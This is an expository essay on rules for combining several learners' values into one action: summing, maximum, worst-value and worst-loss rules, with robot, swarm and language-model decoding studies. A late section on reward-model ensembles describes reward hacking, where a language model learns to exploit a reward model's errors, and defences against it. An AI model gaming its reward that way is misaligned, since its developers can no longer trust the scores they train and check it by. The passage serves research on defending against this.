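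Taking the highest value can lead to the wrong action when actions have uncertain effects. Suppose a robot needs to reach either of two doors. Walking towards the north door gets it there with probability 0.8, while a chute drops it at one door or the other with equal chance. The chute is worth 0.5 for each door alone, so taking the maximum favours walking, even though the chute is certain to reach one of the doors. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that in the worst case every possible set of wanted goals has a different best action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets, so no maximum over a small number of policies can always be right. The loss may be modest in practice when the uncertainty is small. In their 16-goal test, where the robot sometimes slipped in a random direction, the combined policies stayed close to the best possible return at low slip rates and fell below it as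 slipping became more frequent.

The house robot does not meet the conditions either. Its tasks do not end when it picks up one piece of dirt. Its owner also wants it to both collect the dirt and put out the fires, one after the other, but the best-value rule treats these jobs as alternatives.

### Choosing which language model writes next

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so several models can share one output in the way that several agents share one body. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the best-value rule to this problem. Each model had been trained towards a different, hidden reward, and the aim was to produce a response that scored well on a new target reward without retraining.

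At each step, every model proposes ten candidate tokens. The program estimates the target reward that the finished response would get if it added a given token and let the same model write the rest. It subtracts a penalty for how far that model's predictions depart from those of a reference model, and the highest result wins:

max_z max_j [Q_j(s,z) − α KL(π_j, π_ref)]

Here, s is the text so far, z the candidate token, j the model, and KL a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The winning token is added to the text, and all the models continue from there. Every Q-value measures the same target reward rather than the model's own goal, so a model loses nothing when another model's token is chosen. This makes the method much closer to Barreto's case than to Humphrys'.

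Chakraborty and colleagues ran seven tests, each with two models of about 7 billion parameters, on collections of dialogues and questions. They compared Collab with each model alone under a strong existing method of guided decoding, and with a simpler scheme in which each model wrote a whole response and the program kept the one with the higher target reward. Collab had the highest average reward in every test, by a factor of up to 1.56. On 300 prompts per comparison, GPT-4 rated Collab's responses as good as or better than the alternatives in 50% to 73.75% of cases. These figures count ties in Collab's favour, so in the comparison with 50%, against the simpler scheme, Collab won no more often than it lost.

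In one printed example, the question is how many eggs 9 chickens lay in 9 days if 1.5 chickens lay 1.5 eggs in 1.5 days. Collab correctly answered 54, while one of the models on its own answered 81. Switching between two similar models worked poorly, and adding more models of different kinds raised the reward. Generalised policy improvement would suggest this, because near-identical policies offer few different actions to choose from.

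The estimates are a weak point. An exact value would allow for later switches between models, which is infeasible to compute, so Chakraborty and colleagues use a substitute that they call a "crude proxy". This is less worrying because generalised policy improvement also starts from values that assume no switching, but its guarantee requires accurate estimates. Good estimates also take a lot of computation, because the program may have to write out the rest of the response for every candidate. *FutureBridge* (2026) addresses this by training a small reranker. When a small model needs help, it and a larger model both propose tokens, and the reranker picks the one most likely to lead the *small* model to a correct answer, even if the larger model gives another token a higher probability.

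Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*. A method that only chooses among models is not guaranteed to reach the best possible response unless, at every point in the text, at least one of the models is close to optimal. Matching the best available model is a weaker result when all the models are about to make a mistake. Their system picks one specialist model for each token and adds to its scores those of a further model, trained to correct the specialists. Because the scores are added, the winning token can be one that neither model ranked first. The system outperformed earlier token-by-token methods across tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions.

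## Adding the values up

The sum rule chooses the action with the highest total of Q-values, which for agents A, B and C is action 2, with 13. It uses every Q-value in the table, so if B and C each expected −100 from action 1, that action's total would fall from 10 to −190. However, the arbitrator needs the full table, which agents with unshared actions can't supply.

Steven Whitehead, Jonas Karlsson and Josh Tenenberg, at the University of Rochester, tried the rule in 1993 and called it greatest mass. According to Humphrys, they found that it did about as well as the best-value rule, and that both did better than a single learner. Karlsson returned to the problem in his 1997 thesis. Humphrys compared the rule to the utilitarian social welfare function, which ranks ways of dividing goods by total welfare. He never tested the rule, so he argues against it only with reasoning and invented examples.

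With the sum rule, the body takes the opportunities that it misses with the best-value rule. In Humphrys' example, the totals are 1.1 for action 1 and 1.9 for action 2, so the body takes action 2. It also takes action 2 when the agents swap roles, without any tuning of their strengths.

A body that adds the values up can also take a compromise action. In the table for A, B and C, action 4 is everyone's second choice, and its total is 12 against 13 for action 2. If A expected a value of 2 instead of 4 from action 2, that action's total would drop to 11 and the body would take action 4.

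### One agent against six

Humphrys' main objection is that a majority with little at stake can outvote one agent with a great deal at stake. He gave this example with seven agents:

| Agent | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 |
| Each of the other six | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 30 |

The sum rule takes action 2, so six agents gain 2 each and the first agent loses 10. Humphrys pointed out that such a large gap means the first agent cannot recover. If it could return to this state in two steps and have its preferred action taken then, action 2 would be worth 0.6² × 10 = 3.6 to it rather than 0.

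The result depends on how many agents the designer included. With four others instead of six, the totals would be 22 and 20, and the first agent would win. With five, the two actions would tie. A designer who added a second copy of one agent, perhaps as a backup, could therefore change what the body does in a crisis, whereas a copy would make no difference under the best-value rule.

Scaling up the first agent's values does not solve the problem. Multiplying them by anything above 1.2 would get its preferred action chosen in this state, but would also raise its values in every other state, including those where the choice matters little to it. A designer also can't do this for every agent, since they can't all be on a larger scale than the rest.

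A Q-value includes future rewards, so the first agent's 0 already reflects what it will miss. This weakens Humphrys's argument that the body may also do worse over time because an agent that has permanently lost its goal adds nothing to later totals. If the Q-values are accurate and the designer wants only the highest total, action 2 is the correct choice.

Other objections to summing the values are stronger. Discounting makes permanent losses look small. With γ at 0.6, losing a reward of 1 at every step forever lowers a Q-value by only 2.5. Each Q-value is also the return expected if its agent chooses all the later actions, so the total may include rewards that the agents will never collect together. And the designer may want something that a total can't express. Humphrys, for example, did not want a robot that got a high score while ignoring one of its jobs altogether.

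He also gave a case that favours the sum rule:

| Agent | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.98 |

Action 4 gives three agents their highest possible value or close to it, and the sum rule selects it. The other three sensible rules score all the actions equally, because each action has a highest value of 1, a lowest value of 0 and a largest loss of 1. If the third agent expected 1.1 from action 3, both the best-value rule and the worst-loss rule would select action 3, and the other three agents would lose everything.

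Humphrys thought such cases would be rare because a state that is critical for one agent is probably ordinary for the others, so letting that agent choose the action will seldom do the others serious harm. This is plausible for fires and dirt, which turn up in different places, but less so for agents that depend on the same resource. If its battery runs out, for example, the house robot can't do any of its jobs.

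### How the agents share the total

The sum rule depends only on an action's total value, not on how that value is divided among the agents. If one agent expects 100 from one action and nine others expect nothing, while all ten expect 10 from another, the rule ranks the two actions equally because both total 100. If the one agent expected 101, the rule would choose the first action, from which the other nine expect nothing.

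Minimising the spread of the values would favour the equal division, but it would also keep the robot in the doorway when every agent wants it to go north. A measure of spread can help choose between actions with similar totals, but it can't replace the total.

### Counting the winner twice

Tony Prescott's mixed rule, an agent's own gain minus the losses it would cause the others, gives the agent in control more weight than the rest. The body obeys the agent k with the highest score:

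max_k [Q_k(x,a_k) − Σ_{i≠k} (Q_i(x,a_i) − Q_i(x,a_k))]

In the table for A, B and C, if the body obeys A, then A gets 10, B loses 9 and C loses 2, so A's score is 10 − 11 = −1. If it obeys B, then B gets 9, A loses 6 and C loses 2, so B's score is 1. If it obeys C, then C gets 2, A loses 8 and B loses 6, so C's score is −12. B has the highest score, so the body obeys B and takes action 2, as it would under the sum rule.

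The two rules are closely related. Agent k loses nothing under its own suggestion, so the losses of the others are the total loss, which is a constant minus the total value. Write S for that constant, the sum of what all the agents expect from their own suggestions. Agent k's score is then

Q_k(x,a_k) + Σ_i Q_i(x,a_k) − S

This is the total value with the winner's value counted twice, minus S, which is the same for every agent. For A, B and C, S is 21, and the scores are 10 + 10 − 21 = −1, 9 + 13 − 21 = 1 and 2 + 7 − 21 = −12, as before. Prescott's rule still differs in that it chooses only among suggested actions, so it can't produce a compromise.

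Humphrys saw the rule as a middle ground between the best-value rule and the collective ones. It takes the missed opportunity, because the second agent scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the first scores only 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. It also protects the first of the seven agents, which scores 10 − 12 = −2, while each of the others scores 5 − 10 = −5.

With more agents, summing the values no longer rescues the first one. With eight others instead of six, the first agent's score falls to 10 − 16 = −6, while each of the others still scores −5, because obeying any of them harms only the first agent. The body therefore takes action 2, as Humphrys noted in his nine-agent version of the example.

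A designer could count the winner more than twice. If the rule counts it w times, the first agent wins as long as the number of others is below 5 + 2.5(w − 1). When w is 1, the rule is the sum rule restricted to suggested actions, and the limit is 5. Prescott's rule, where w is 2, raises the limit to 7.5. As w grows, the rule approaches the best-value rule, under which the agent with the highest value can't be outvoted but opportunities are missed. Extra weight also makes the division less equal. If one agent expects 100 from one action and the other nine expect nothing, while all ten expect 10 from another action, the sums are tied and Prescott's rule chooses the first action.

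### Four bodily needs

An animal has to keep its levels of water, food and other necessities within bounds, which is called homeostasis. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) used this task to compare the sum rule with a single learner. A simulated creature moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful near a different corner. Its internal level of each resource rose when it stepped on a square containing that resource and otherwise fell slowly. Each level started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Staying in one corner would satisfy one need while the other three levels fell.

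One version of the creature had a single neural network and one reward for all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, each with a reward for one need, and took the action with the highest total Q-value across the four. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and all the networks received the same information.

The rewards gave more weight to urgent needs. Each of the four networks received a reward equal to the fall in the squared distance between its level and the target of 5. Raising a level from 1 to 2 therefore earned 16 − 9 = 7, while raising one from 3 to 4 earned 4 − 1 = 3. Because the agent with the most pressing need tends to have the most at stake, this gives some protection against the outvoting that worried Humphrys. Enough agents with smaller needs could still outvote it.

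A learning program usually has to try random actions at first, or it may settle on a poor habit. Dulberg and colleagues varied how long the creature took to go from acting entirely at random to acting at random 1% of the time. A longer period helped the single network, but the four networks did at least as well as the best single networks even when the period lasted only one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the networks help one another explore, because when the thirst agent determines the move, the hunger agent learns about parts of the grid that it would not have visited.

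Halfway through another test, they fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the networks had encountered. The single network got worse at controlling the other three levels and did not clearly recover. The four networks kept those levels steady, although each also received the abnormal number as an input.

Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that suited the single network best, so the comparison did not favour the four networks. They did not test any other way of combining the four. The results are therefore evidence for having separate learners, but they do not show that adding the values works better than, say, taking the highest. The needs also had the same target, starting level and reward formula, which made their Q-values unusually easy to compare.

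A later study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in a wider variety of simulated environments. It again found that separate learners explored without being told to and coped better with change. They also still kept their levels steady as the number of needs grew, although Humphrys had expected collective rules to do badly with many agents.

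### Rescue boats with a weighted sum

Robots that use the sum rule often give each agent a weight. Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, sent teams of robot boats to search a river for simulated swimmers. Each boat had three agents. One headed for swimmers, one followed the maritime right-of-way rules, and one steered the boat back when it neared the edge of its permitted area. Each agent gave a value to every heading and speed, and the boat took the combination with the highest weighted total:

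max_a Σ_i w_i f_i(x,a)

Here f_i is the value agent i gives the action, and w_i is its weight. Hand-written formulas produced the values for every agent except the rescue agent, a neural network that Gonzalez and colleagues evolved in simulation by keeping and varying the networks that helped their teams most.

Summing the values did not always protect the agents with less influence. In three trials of eight boats each, four, three and four boats left the permitted area. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the rescue agent could outweigh the agent that kept the boat in bounds, causing wide turns near the edge. They suggest giving the boundary agent more weight. With a simple hand-written rescue agent, two boats left the area in each trial.

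A boat can recover from a wide turn, but a collision could wreck it, so Gonzalez and colleagues added a separate controller that could override the chosen action if a collision was imminent. They did this partly because a badly weighted total might be highest for a dangerous course. One practical answer to Humphrys' objection is therefore to use the sum for ordinary trade-offs and give a veto to any agent that faces a loss it can't recover from. The controller was meant to keep boats 13 metres apart, but in the six river runs with eight boats, boats came within 4 metres of each other nine times.

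The weights can also let an operator change priorities without retraining the boats, provided the agents' behaviour allows a trade-off between the goals. In simulation, Gonzalez and colleagues sent four rescue boats into an area crowded with eight other vessels and shifted weight from the rescue agent to the right-of-way agent in steps of 10%. With an evolved rescue agent, different weights gave different balances between swimmers rescued and near misses. With a hand-written rescue agent, by 200 seconds into the mission one setting gave both the most rescues and the fewest near misses, so changing the weights offered no useful choice.

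### Adding votes in a robot swarm

Some systems that appear to use the sum rule add up something other than Q-values. In Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, each robot in a simulated swarm had eight sensors facing different directions and a separate learner for each sensor. When another robot came too close, every learner suggested one of eight directions to move in. A component called the council added up these suggestions, turned the totals into probabilities and used those to pick a direction at random.

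Each learner had one vote, however much it stood to lose. The council gave the full vote to the direction the learner suggested and smaller amounts to nearby directions, following a bell curve, so that learners who disagreed could settle on a direction between their suggestions. Whether they did depends on the curve's width. The printed algorithm measures angles in degrees and sets the curve's standard deviation to 2. With directions 45 degrees apart, the neighbouring directions would get almost nothing, and the council would pick each direction in proportion to its votes. If the 2 means two steps around the compass, one vote for north and one for east would give north-east 1.76 and north only 1.61.

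The learners had no conflicting goals, because they all received the same reward. Shtossel and Kaminka split up the learning to save memory, which is scarce on small robots. Eight learners with two states each need 16 states in total, while one learner tracking all eight sensors needs 256. They tested swarms of 4 to 36 robots that collected items in three arenas.

The results were mixed. In the first arena, all the methods did equally well with up to twelve robots, but in the most crowded conditions a learner with all 256 states collected more. In the second, where the base was in a corner, the council did better than that learner with few robots and worse with many. In the third, which had two bases, the council beat random movement but struggled to match a standard, hand-designed method of avoiding collisions. Shtossel and Kaminka suspect that the random choice made the robots' behaviour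 inconsistent there. Always taking the direction with the highest total would avoid that problem, but they did not test such a rule.

### Adding the scores of language models

Adding also offers a way to combine language models that have different aims. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, started with models that shared a common ancestor, the reference model, but had each been trained towards a different reward, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A user gives each reward a weight, w_i, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, the program adds the logarithms of the models' probabilities for each possible token, multiplied by the weights, and takes the token with the highest total:

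max_z Σ_i w_i log π_i(z | s)

Here π_i(z | s) is the probability that model i gives to token z after the text so far, s.

The reason for adding logarithms lies in how the models were trained. Training usually rewards a model for good responses and penalises it for departing from the reference model, with a strength β. For the most common penalty, a perfectly trained model gives response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R_i(y)/β), where R_i is its reward. Taking logarithms and adding them with the weights gives

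Σ_i w_i log π_i(y) = log π_ref(y) + (1/β) Σ_i w_i R_i(y) + constant

The right-hand side is what a single model would have learned from training on the weighted total of the rewards. So the program can act on that total without access to any of the rewards and without training a new model. The derivation applies to whole responses and assumes perfect training. Choosing one token at a time is an approximation that makes the method fast enough to use.

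Shi and colleagues tested this with models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, the overall reward was 12.8% higher than when they averaged the models' parameters into one model. Retraining a model for each set of weights balanced harmlessness and humour better, but took more computation. In another test, they combined three models of different sizes. The best weights reduced toxic output to nearly zero on one benchmark and improved scores for coding, mathematics and general reasoning by 7.9% to 33.3%. Poor writing can still get a high score from a reward model, so they also printed sample responses for readers to judge.

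Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, and this can change which token wins. Suppose two equally weighted models choose among three tokens:

| Token | First model | Second model | Sum of probabilities | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.016 |
| Y | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.057 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.030 |

Adding the probabilities favours X, while adding their logarithms favours Y, a compromise that neither model ranked first. The logarithm of a probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit. A model can therefore almost veto a token by giving it a tiny probability, but it can't ensure a token is chosen just by giving it a high one. This is useful if one of the models is there to prevent harmful output.

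Multiplying the values is less useful for an agent that urgently needs one particular action. Humphrys gave an example in which one agent expects 2.5 from the first action and 0.1 from any other, while three agents expect 0.1 from the first and 0.3 from any other. Adding the values gives 2.8 for the first action and 1.0 for each of the others, so the first action is chosen. Multiplying them gives 0.0025 for the first action and 0.0027 for each of the others, so one of the others is chosen.

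Later methods still add values together but change what goes into the sum. *MATO* (2026) uses one model with a different instruction for each objective and adjusts the weights while the model is running. It also adds the model's probabilities under an instruction that describes all the objectives together, which keeps the result close to what the model would write if it considered them all at once.

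*Merge and Guide* (2025) criticises combining separate specialist models because the result relies too heavily on what those models can already do, and because running several models takes extra time and memory. It instead merges the specialists into one model and uses a second model to adjust the merged model's scores. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs extra memory, and they reduce the amount by storing each specialist as a small set of changes to a shared model.

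## Protecting the worst-off agent: lowest value or largest loss

The sum rule can leave one agent with nothing if enough others each gain a little. The worst-value rule and the worst-loss rule prevent this by scoring each action only by the agent that does worst under it. For agents A, B and C, the worst-value rule uses the lowest Q-value and selects action 3, while the worst-loss rule uses the largest loss and selects action 4. Both rules need the full table and can choose a compromise action.

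### An agent that does badly whatever happens

In *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, Humphrys compared the worst-value rule to John Rawls' maximin principle, under which a society's welfare depends only on the welfare of its worst-off member. Rawls meant the principle for judging a society's basic institutions by people's prospects over their whole lives. The worst-value rule applies to one action at a time, and an agent may be the worst off at that moment only because the fire it must deal with is at the other end of the house.

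In the example, C's values for the four actions (0, 0, 2 and 1) determine the choice because they are the lowest in each column. A and B have no influence unless their values drop below C's. Choosing action 3 over action 4 raises C's value by 1 but lowers A's by 4 and B's by 2.

Humphrys objected that an agent with very low values for every action can spoil the choice for the others. Suppose a fourth agent, D, expects −19.9 from action 1 and −20 from anything else. The rule now takes action 1, which gains 0.1 for D but gives B and C 0. If D expected −20 from every action, the actions would all tie and the body would act at random, controlled by an agent that "can't score anything anyway". The best-value rule has the opposite fault, since an agent that receives only punishments can hardly ever win under it.

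Decision theorists have the same complaint about maximin as a rule for choosing without knowing the state of the world. As Puppe and Schlag (2006) put it, the rule focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They found that the conditions Milnor used to characterise maximin require a person to consider the worst state only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If the payoffs in one state are always below those in all the others, a person can ignore that state without violating the conditions. By analogy, a designer could leave D out of the comparison, because all its values are below everyone else's, but this reasoning would not exclude C, whose values overlap with B's.

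C can also lose control through a change that doesn't affect its preferences. With γ at 0.6, an extra reward of 4 at every timestep, whatever the body did, would raise all of C's Q-values by 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10. C would still prefer action 3 by the same margins, but the lowest values in the four columns would be 0, 4, 2 and 5, so the rule would select action 4.

### Losses instead of values

An extra reward of this kind doesn't affect the worst-loss rule's choice, because adding 10 to every number in C's row leaves C's losses at 2, 2, 0 and 1. D doesn't affect the choice either, because its losses are 0 under action 1 and 0.1 under the others. Humphrys therefore preferred the worst-loss rule. An agent can still control the body under this rule, but only if it has much more to lose than the others from every action except its own.

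The worst-loss rule protects agents against large drops, but it can leave other agents with little. In Humphrys's example, one action gives 100 to one agent and the other gives 10 to each of ten. The largest loss is 10 under the unequal action and 90 under the equal one, where the first agent gets 10 instead of 100. The worst-loss rule therefore chooses the unequal action, although Humphrys hoped it would balance equality and total wealth. The worst-value rule chooses the equal action.

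In decision theory, the worst-loss rule is called minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. He called maximin "ultra-pessimistic", partly because following it can mean ignoring any amount of useful evidence. Suppose a test costs 1 and would reveal the state, but in one possible state every decision yields −20. Buying the test lowers the worst outcome to −21, so someone following maximin would not buy it, however much it would help in the other states. The −20 state has the same effect as agent D. Under minimax regret, the test adds only 1 to the regret in that state and may remove a much larger regret in other states.

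The charge of pessimism is weaker against a rule for agents, because C really will get whatever the chosen action gives it. The remaining objection is that the other agents may lose too much for the sake of a small improvement to C's position.

### Guarding against a loss that won't happen

A designer who wants to prevent large losses might search the whole table for the largest loss that any agent could suffer, and then obey that agent. Humphrys used this example to show why that is a mistake:

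| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Second agent | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Third agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fourth agent | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Largest loss | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total value | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.48 |

The largest possible loss is 1, which the first agent would suffer under action 2 and the second under action 1. If the body obeys the first agent to protect that agent from action 2, it takes action 1 and the second agent loses 1. This choice causes a loss as large as the one it was meant to prevent, and gives the lowest total value in the table.

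Neither agent needed this protection, because the body could have taken action 3 or action 4. Humphrys concluded that a body should not fear an event that will not happen. The worst-loss rule avoids this mistake because it is based on the losses that would occur together under a single action. It selects action 3, under which no agent loses more than 0.3.

The sum rule would take action 4 instead, where the third agent loses 0.5 and the others lose almost nothing. The losses total 0.52 under action 4 and 0.9 under action 3, where three agents lose 0.3 each. Humphrys acknowledged that under his approach one agent's loss of 0.5 outweighs three losses of 0.3, because the number of agents doesn't matter. Adding a hundred copies of the fourth agent would not change which action is chosen.

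The worst-loss rule favours the agent with the most to lose, however many agents are on the other side. This is an advantage in the seven-agent example, where one agent has 10 at stake and the other six have 2 each, so summing favours the six. But the worst-loss rule would also favour an agent that stood to lose 2.1 over six thousand that stood to lose 2 each. Humphrys did not test either of the two protective rules in the simulated house. He tested W-learning, which approximates the worst-loss rule when agents can only suggest actions.

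### Breaking ties with leximin

Leximin, economists' refinement of maximin, makes some use of the other agents' values. It compares the lowest value under each action, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. In the table for A, B and C, the values from lowest to highest are 0, 0, 10 for action 1 and 0, 4, 9 for action 2. The lowest values tie, and action 2 has the higher second-lowest value, so leximin ranks it higher. Leximin always meets the admissibility condition, which maximin can fail when there is a tie.

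If D expects exactly −20 from every action, leximin chooses as if D were absent, but if D's values differ by even 0.1, the actions no longer tie and D determines the choice again. A designer can apply the same procedure to losses, comparing the largest, then the second-largest. Under either version, the number of badly-off agents matters only when actions tie on the worst results.

### A choice that depends on an option nobody takes

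In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret can change its choice when an option that the person was not going to take disappears. The worst-loss rule has the same fault. It takes action 4 for A, B and C, so removing action 1 ought to make no difference. But A's best remaining value is then 6 instead of 10, and its losses shrink:

| Agent | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
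|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest loss | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The rule now takes action 2, even though none of the agents' values for the remaining actions has changed. While action 1 was available, A lost 6 under action 2, which was enough to exclude it. The sum rule takes action 2 with or without action 1, and the worst-value rule takes action 3 either way.

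In fact, if the worst-loss rule compares action 2 with any one of the other three actions on its own, it takes action 2 each time. It takes action 4 only when more options are available. With other values, comparing actions in pairs can go round in a circle:

| Agent | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Here the rule selects action 2 over action 1, action 3 over action 2, and action 1 over action 3, each time because one agent would otherwise lose 3. If a program compared actions two at a time and kept the winner, its result would depend on the order of the comparisons.

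One reply in decision theory is that rival rules lack other desirable properties. Minimax regret satisfies a version of the independence condition that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made central to expected utility theory, but maximin does not. Suppose there is an even chance that a fault will replace the body's chosen action with a default action worth 10 to C and 0 to A and B. The fault is equally likely whatever the body chooses, so it seems irrelevant to the choice. The possible fault halves every expected loss, so the worst-loss rule still selects action 4. But the lowest expected values for actions 1 to 4 become 0, 2, 1 and 2.5, so the worst-value rule switches from action 3 to action 4.

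Another reply is that a decision-maker only needs to choose well from the options it has, and needn't be consistent across sets of options it will never face. This has some force for the house robot, which always has the same nine moves. But the inner walls of the house sometimes shift, and a blocked move amounts to standing still. A wall could therefore change the robot's choice by blocking a square it was not going to enter. Defenders can also point out that people commonly behave in a similar way, although that doesn't make the behaviour wise. In the decoy effect, adding an option that is plainly worse than another changes which of the original options people prefer.

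Chernoff's own conditions left only the rule that treats all states as equally likely. If agents take the place of states, this is the sum rule. Chernoff was unhappy with this result and delayed publication for a few years, hoping time would resolve the issue. To a statistician, equal probabilities are a claim about the world that may be false. Equal weights for agents are easier to defend, because a designer can decide that the agents' goals matter equally.

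### Several estimates of one quantity

Taking the minimum is easier to justify when the rows of the table are uncertain estimates of the same quantity. If A, B and C were three estimates of one Q-value, C's 0 under action 1 would suggest that A's 10 might be wrong. The action with the highest minimum would then be the cautious choice, and choosing it would not sacrifice anyone's goal, because the rows would not represent separate agents.

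Reinforcement learning programs often use the minimum in this way. A Q-learner tends to pick overestimates, and it passes their errors back to earlier states. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced clipped double Q-learning, in which two neural networks, called critics, estimate the same value. Each learns from a target that uses the lower of the two estimates:

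target = r + γ min[Q_1(y,b), Q_2(y,b)]

Here b is the action that the program would take in the new state, y. Taking the minimum also steers the program towards states where the estimates are more reliable, because the lower of two noisy estimates tends to fall as the noise increases.

*RE-SAC* (2026) notes that the minimum of two critics' estimates equals their average minus half the difference between them. Estimates of 9 and 12 have an average of 10.5 and differ by 3, so the minimum is 10.5 − 1.5 = 9. Taking the minimum therefore penalises disagreement, but if both estimates are too high by the same amount, the penalty does not change and the error remains.

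Taking the minimum over more critics gives a more pessimistic estimate. If the critics' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, *UNIQ* (2026) gives the expected minimum as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, about 0.56 for two critics and 1.54 for ten. Some pessimism may be worthwhile. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), values that are too low may slow learning, while values that are too high can drive a program towards actions that only appear to be good.

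Recent experiments suggest that the best amount of pessimism depends on the rest of the program. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoid robots without layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a neural network on a steady scale. They found that the minimum of two critics generally worked better than the average. Later that year, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, the same group added layer normalisation and found that the average worked better. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) tested a program that chooses from a fixed list of actions and found that taking the minimum did no harm, although earlier work had blamed it for poor results.

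Developers of language models face a similar problem with reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a response. Training a language model to score well on one reward model can teach it to exploit that model's errors, which is called reward hacking. One defence is to train several reward models and use their lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the average and the minimum are the two extremes of a single formula:

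r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

E averages the reward models' scores, r. r̃ approaches the average score as β grows large and the minimum score as β approaches zero. Suppose eight reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. The formula gives 0.18 when β is 1 and −0.84 when β is 0.1.

A common alternative subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. This matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a bell curve and the amount subtracted is the variance divided by 2β. In the example, though, where β is 0.1, it gives about −3, far below any of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues consider the minimum suitable when a reward model could be arbitrarily wrong in some direction. But the minimum discards every score but one, which they use to explain why earlier experiments sometimes found it worse than the average when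 the reward models were few or made similar mistakes.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum without using separate reward models. It trains several language models on different parts of the preference data, works out the reward each one implies, and uses the lowest.

Shared mistakes are a problem for averages and minimums alike. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe each score as the true quality plus an error. If J judges' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

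J_eff = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2. If every judge overrates long responses by the same amount, the minimum of their scores for a long response is also too high by that amount.

The judges may agree closely while all being wrong. Afrin and Shihab proved that a shared error cannot be detected from the judges' scores alone, because the scores would be identical if the response really were that much better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as the result of a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

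### Raising the lowest objective as a model writes

A language model may also have several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that a developer does not want to sacrifice. Shi and colleagues' method of adding scores needs a weight for each objective. RMOD, which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, instead sets the weights as the model generates text, to raise whichever objective is doing worst.

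In the main tests, a reference model with about 2 billion parameters proposed 16 candidate continuations at a time, each 16 tokens long. For each objective, a smaller trained model predicted the reward that the finished response would get if the program added that continuation and the reference model wrote the rest. RMOD then approximately solved this problem:

max_π min_w [λ Σ_g w_g V_g(π) − KL(π, π_ref)]

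Here π assigns a probability to each continuation, V_g(π) is the expected reward on objective g, and the weights w_g are at least 0 and add up to 1. λ sets how much the rewards count relative to the KL penalty. For any π, minimising over the weights puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest expected reward. The formula therefore applies the worst-value rule to probabilities over continuations, with a penalty for departing from the reference model.

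The maximum and minimum can be taken in either order here, so the program can find the weights first. It starts with equal weights and repeatedly adjusts them to minimise the best achievable score. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected reward, and any objective with zero weight has an expected reward at least as high. A high λ tends to concentrate the weights on one objective, while a low λ keeps them nearly equal. Once it has found the weights, the program takes the continuation with the highest weighted total and starts again.

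This last step can choose differently from the plain worst-value rule. Suppose three equally likely continuations have predicted rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9). The worst-value rule selects the third. By symmetry, RMOD gives the two objectives equal weights, so the weighted totals are 1, 1 and 0.9, and it selects one of the unbalanced continuations. RMOD can correct the imbalance in later blocks because it recalculates the weights for each one. In one response, it weighted truthfulness heavily at first and gave weight to safety later.

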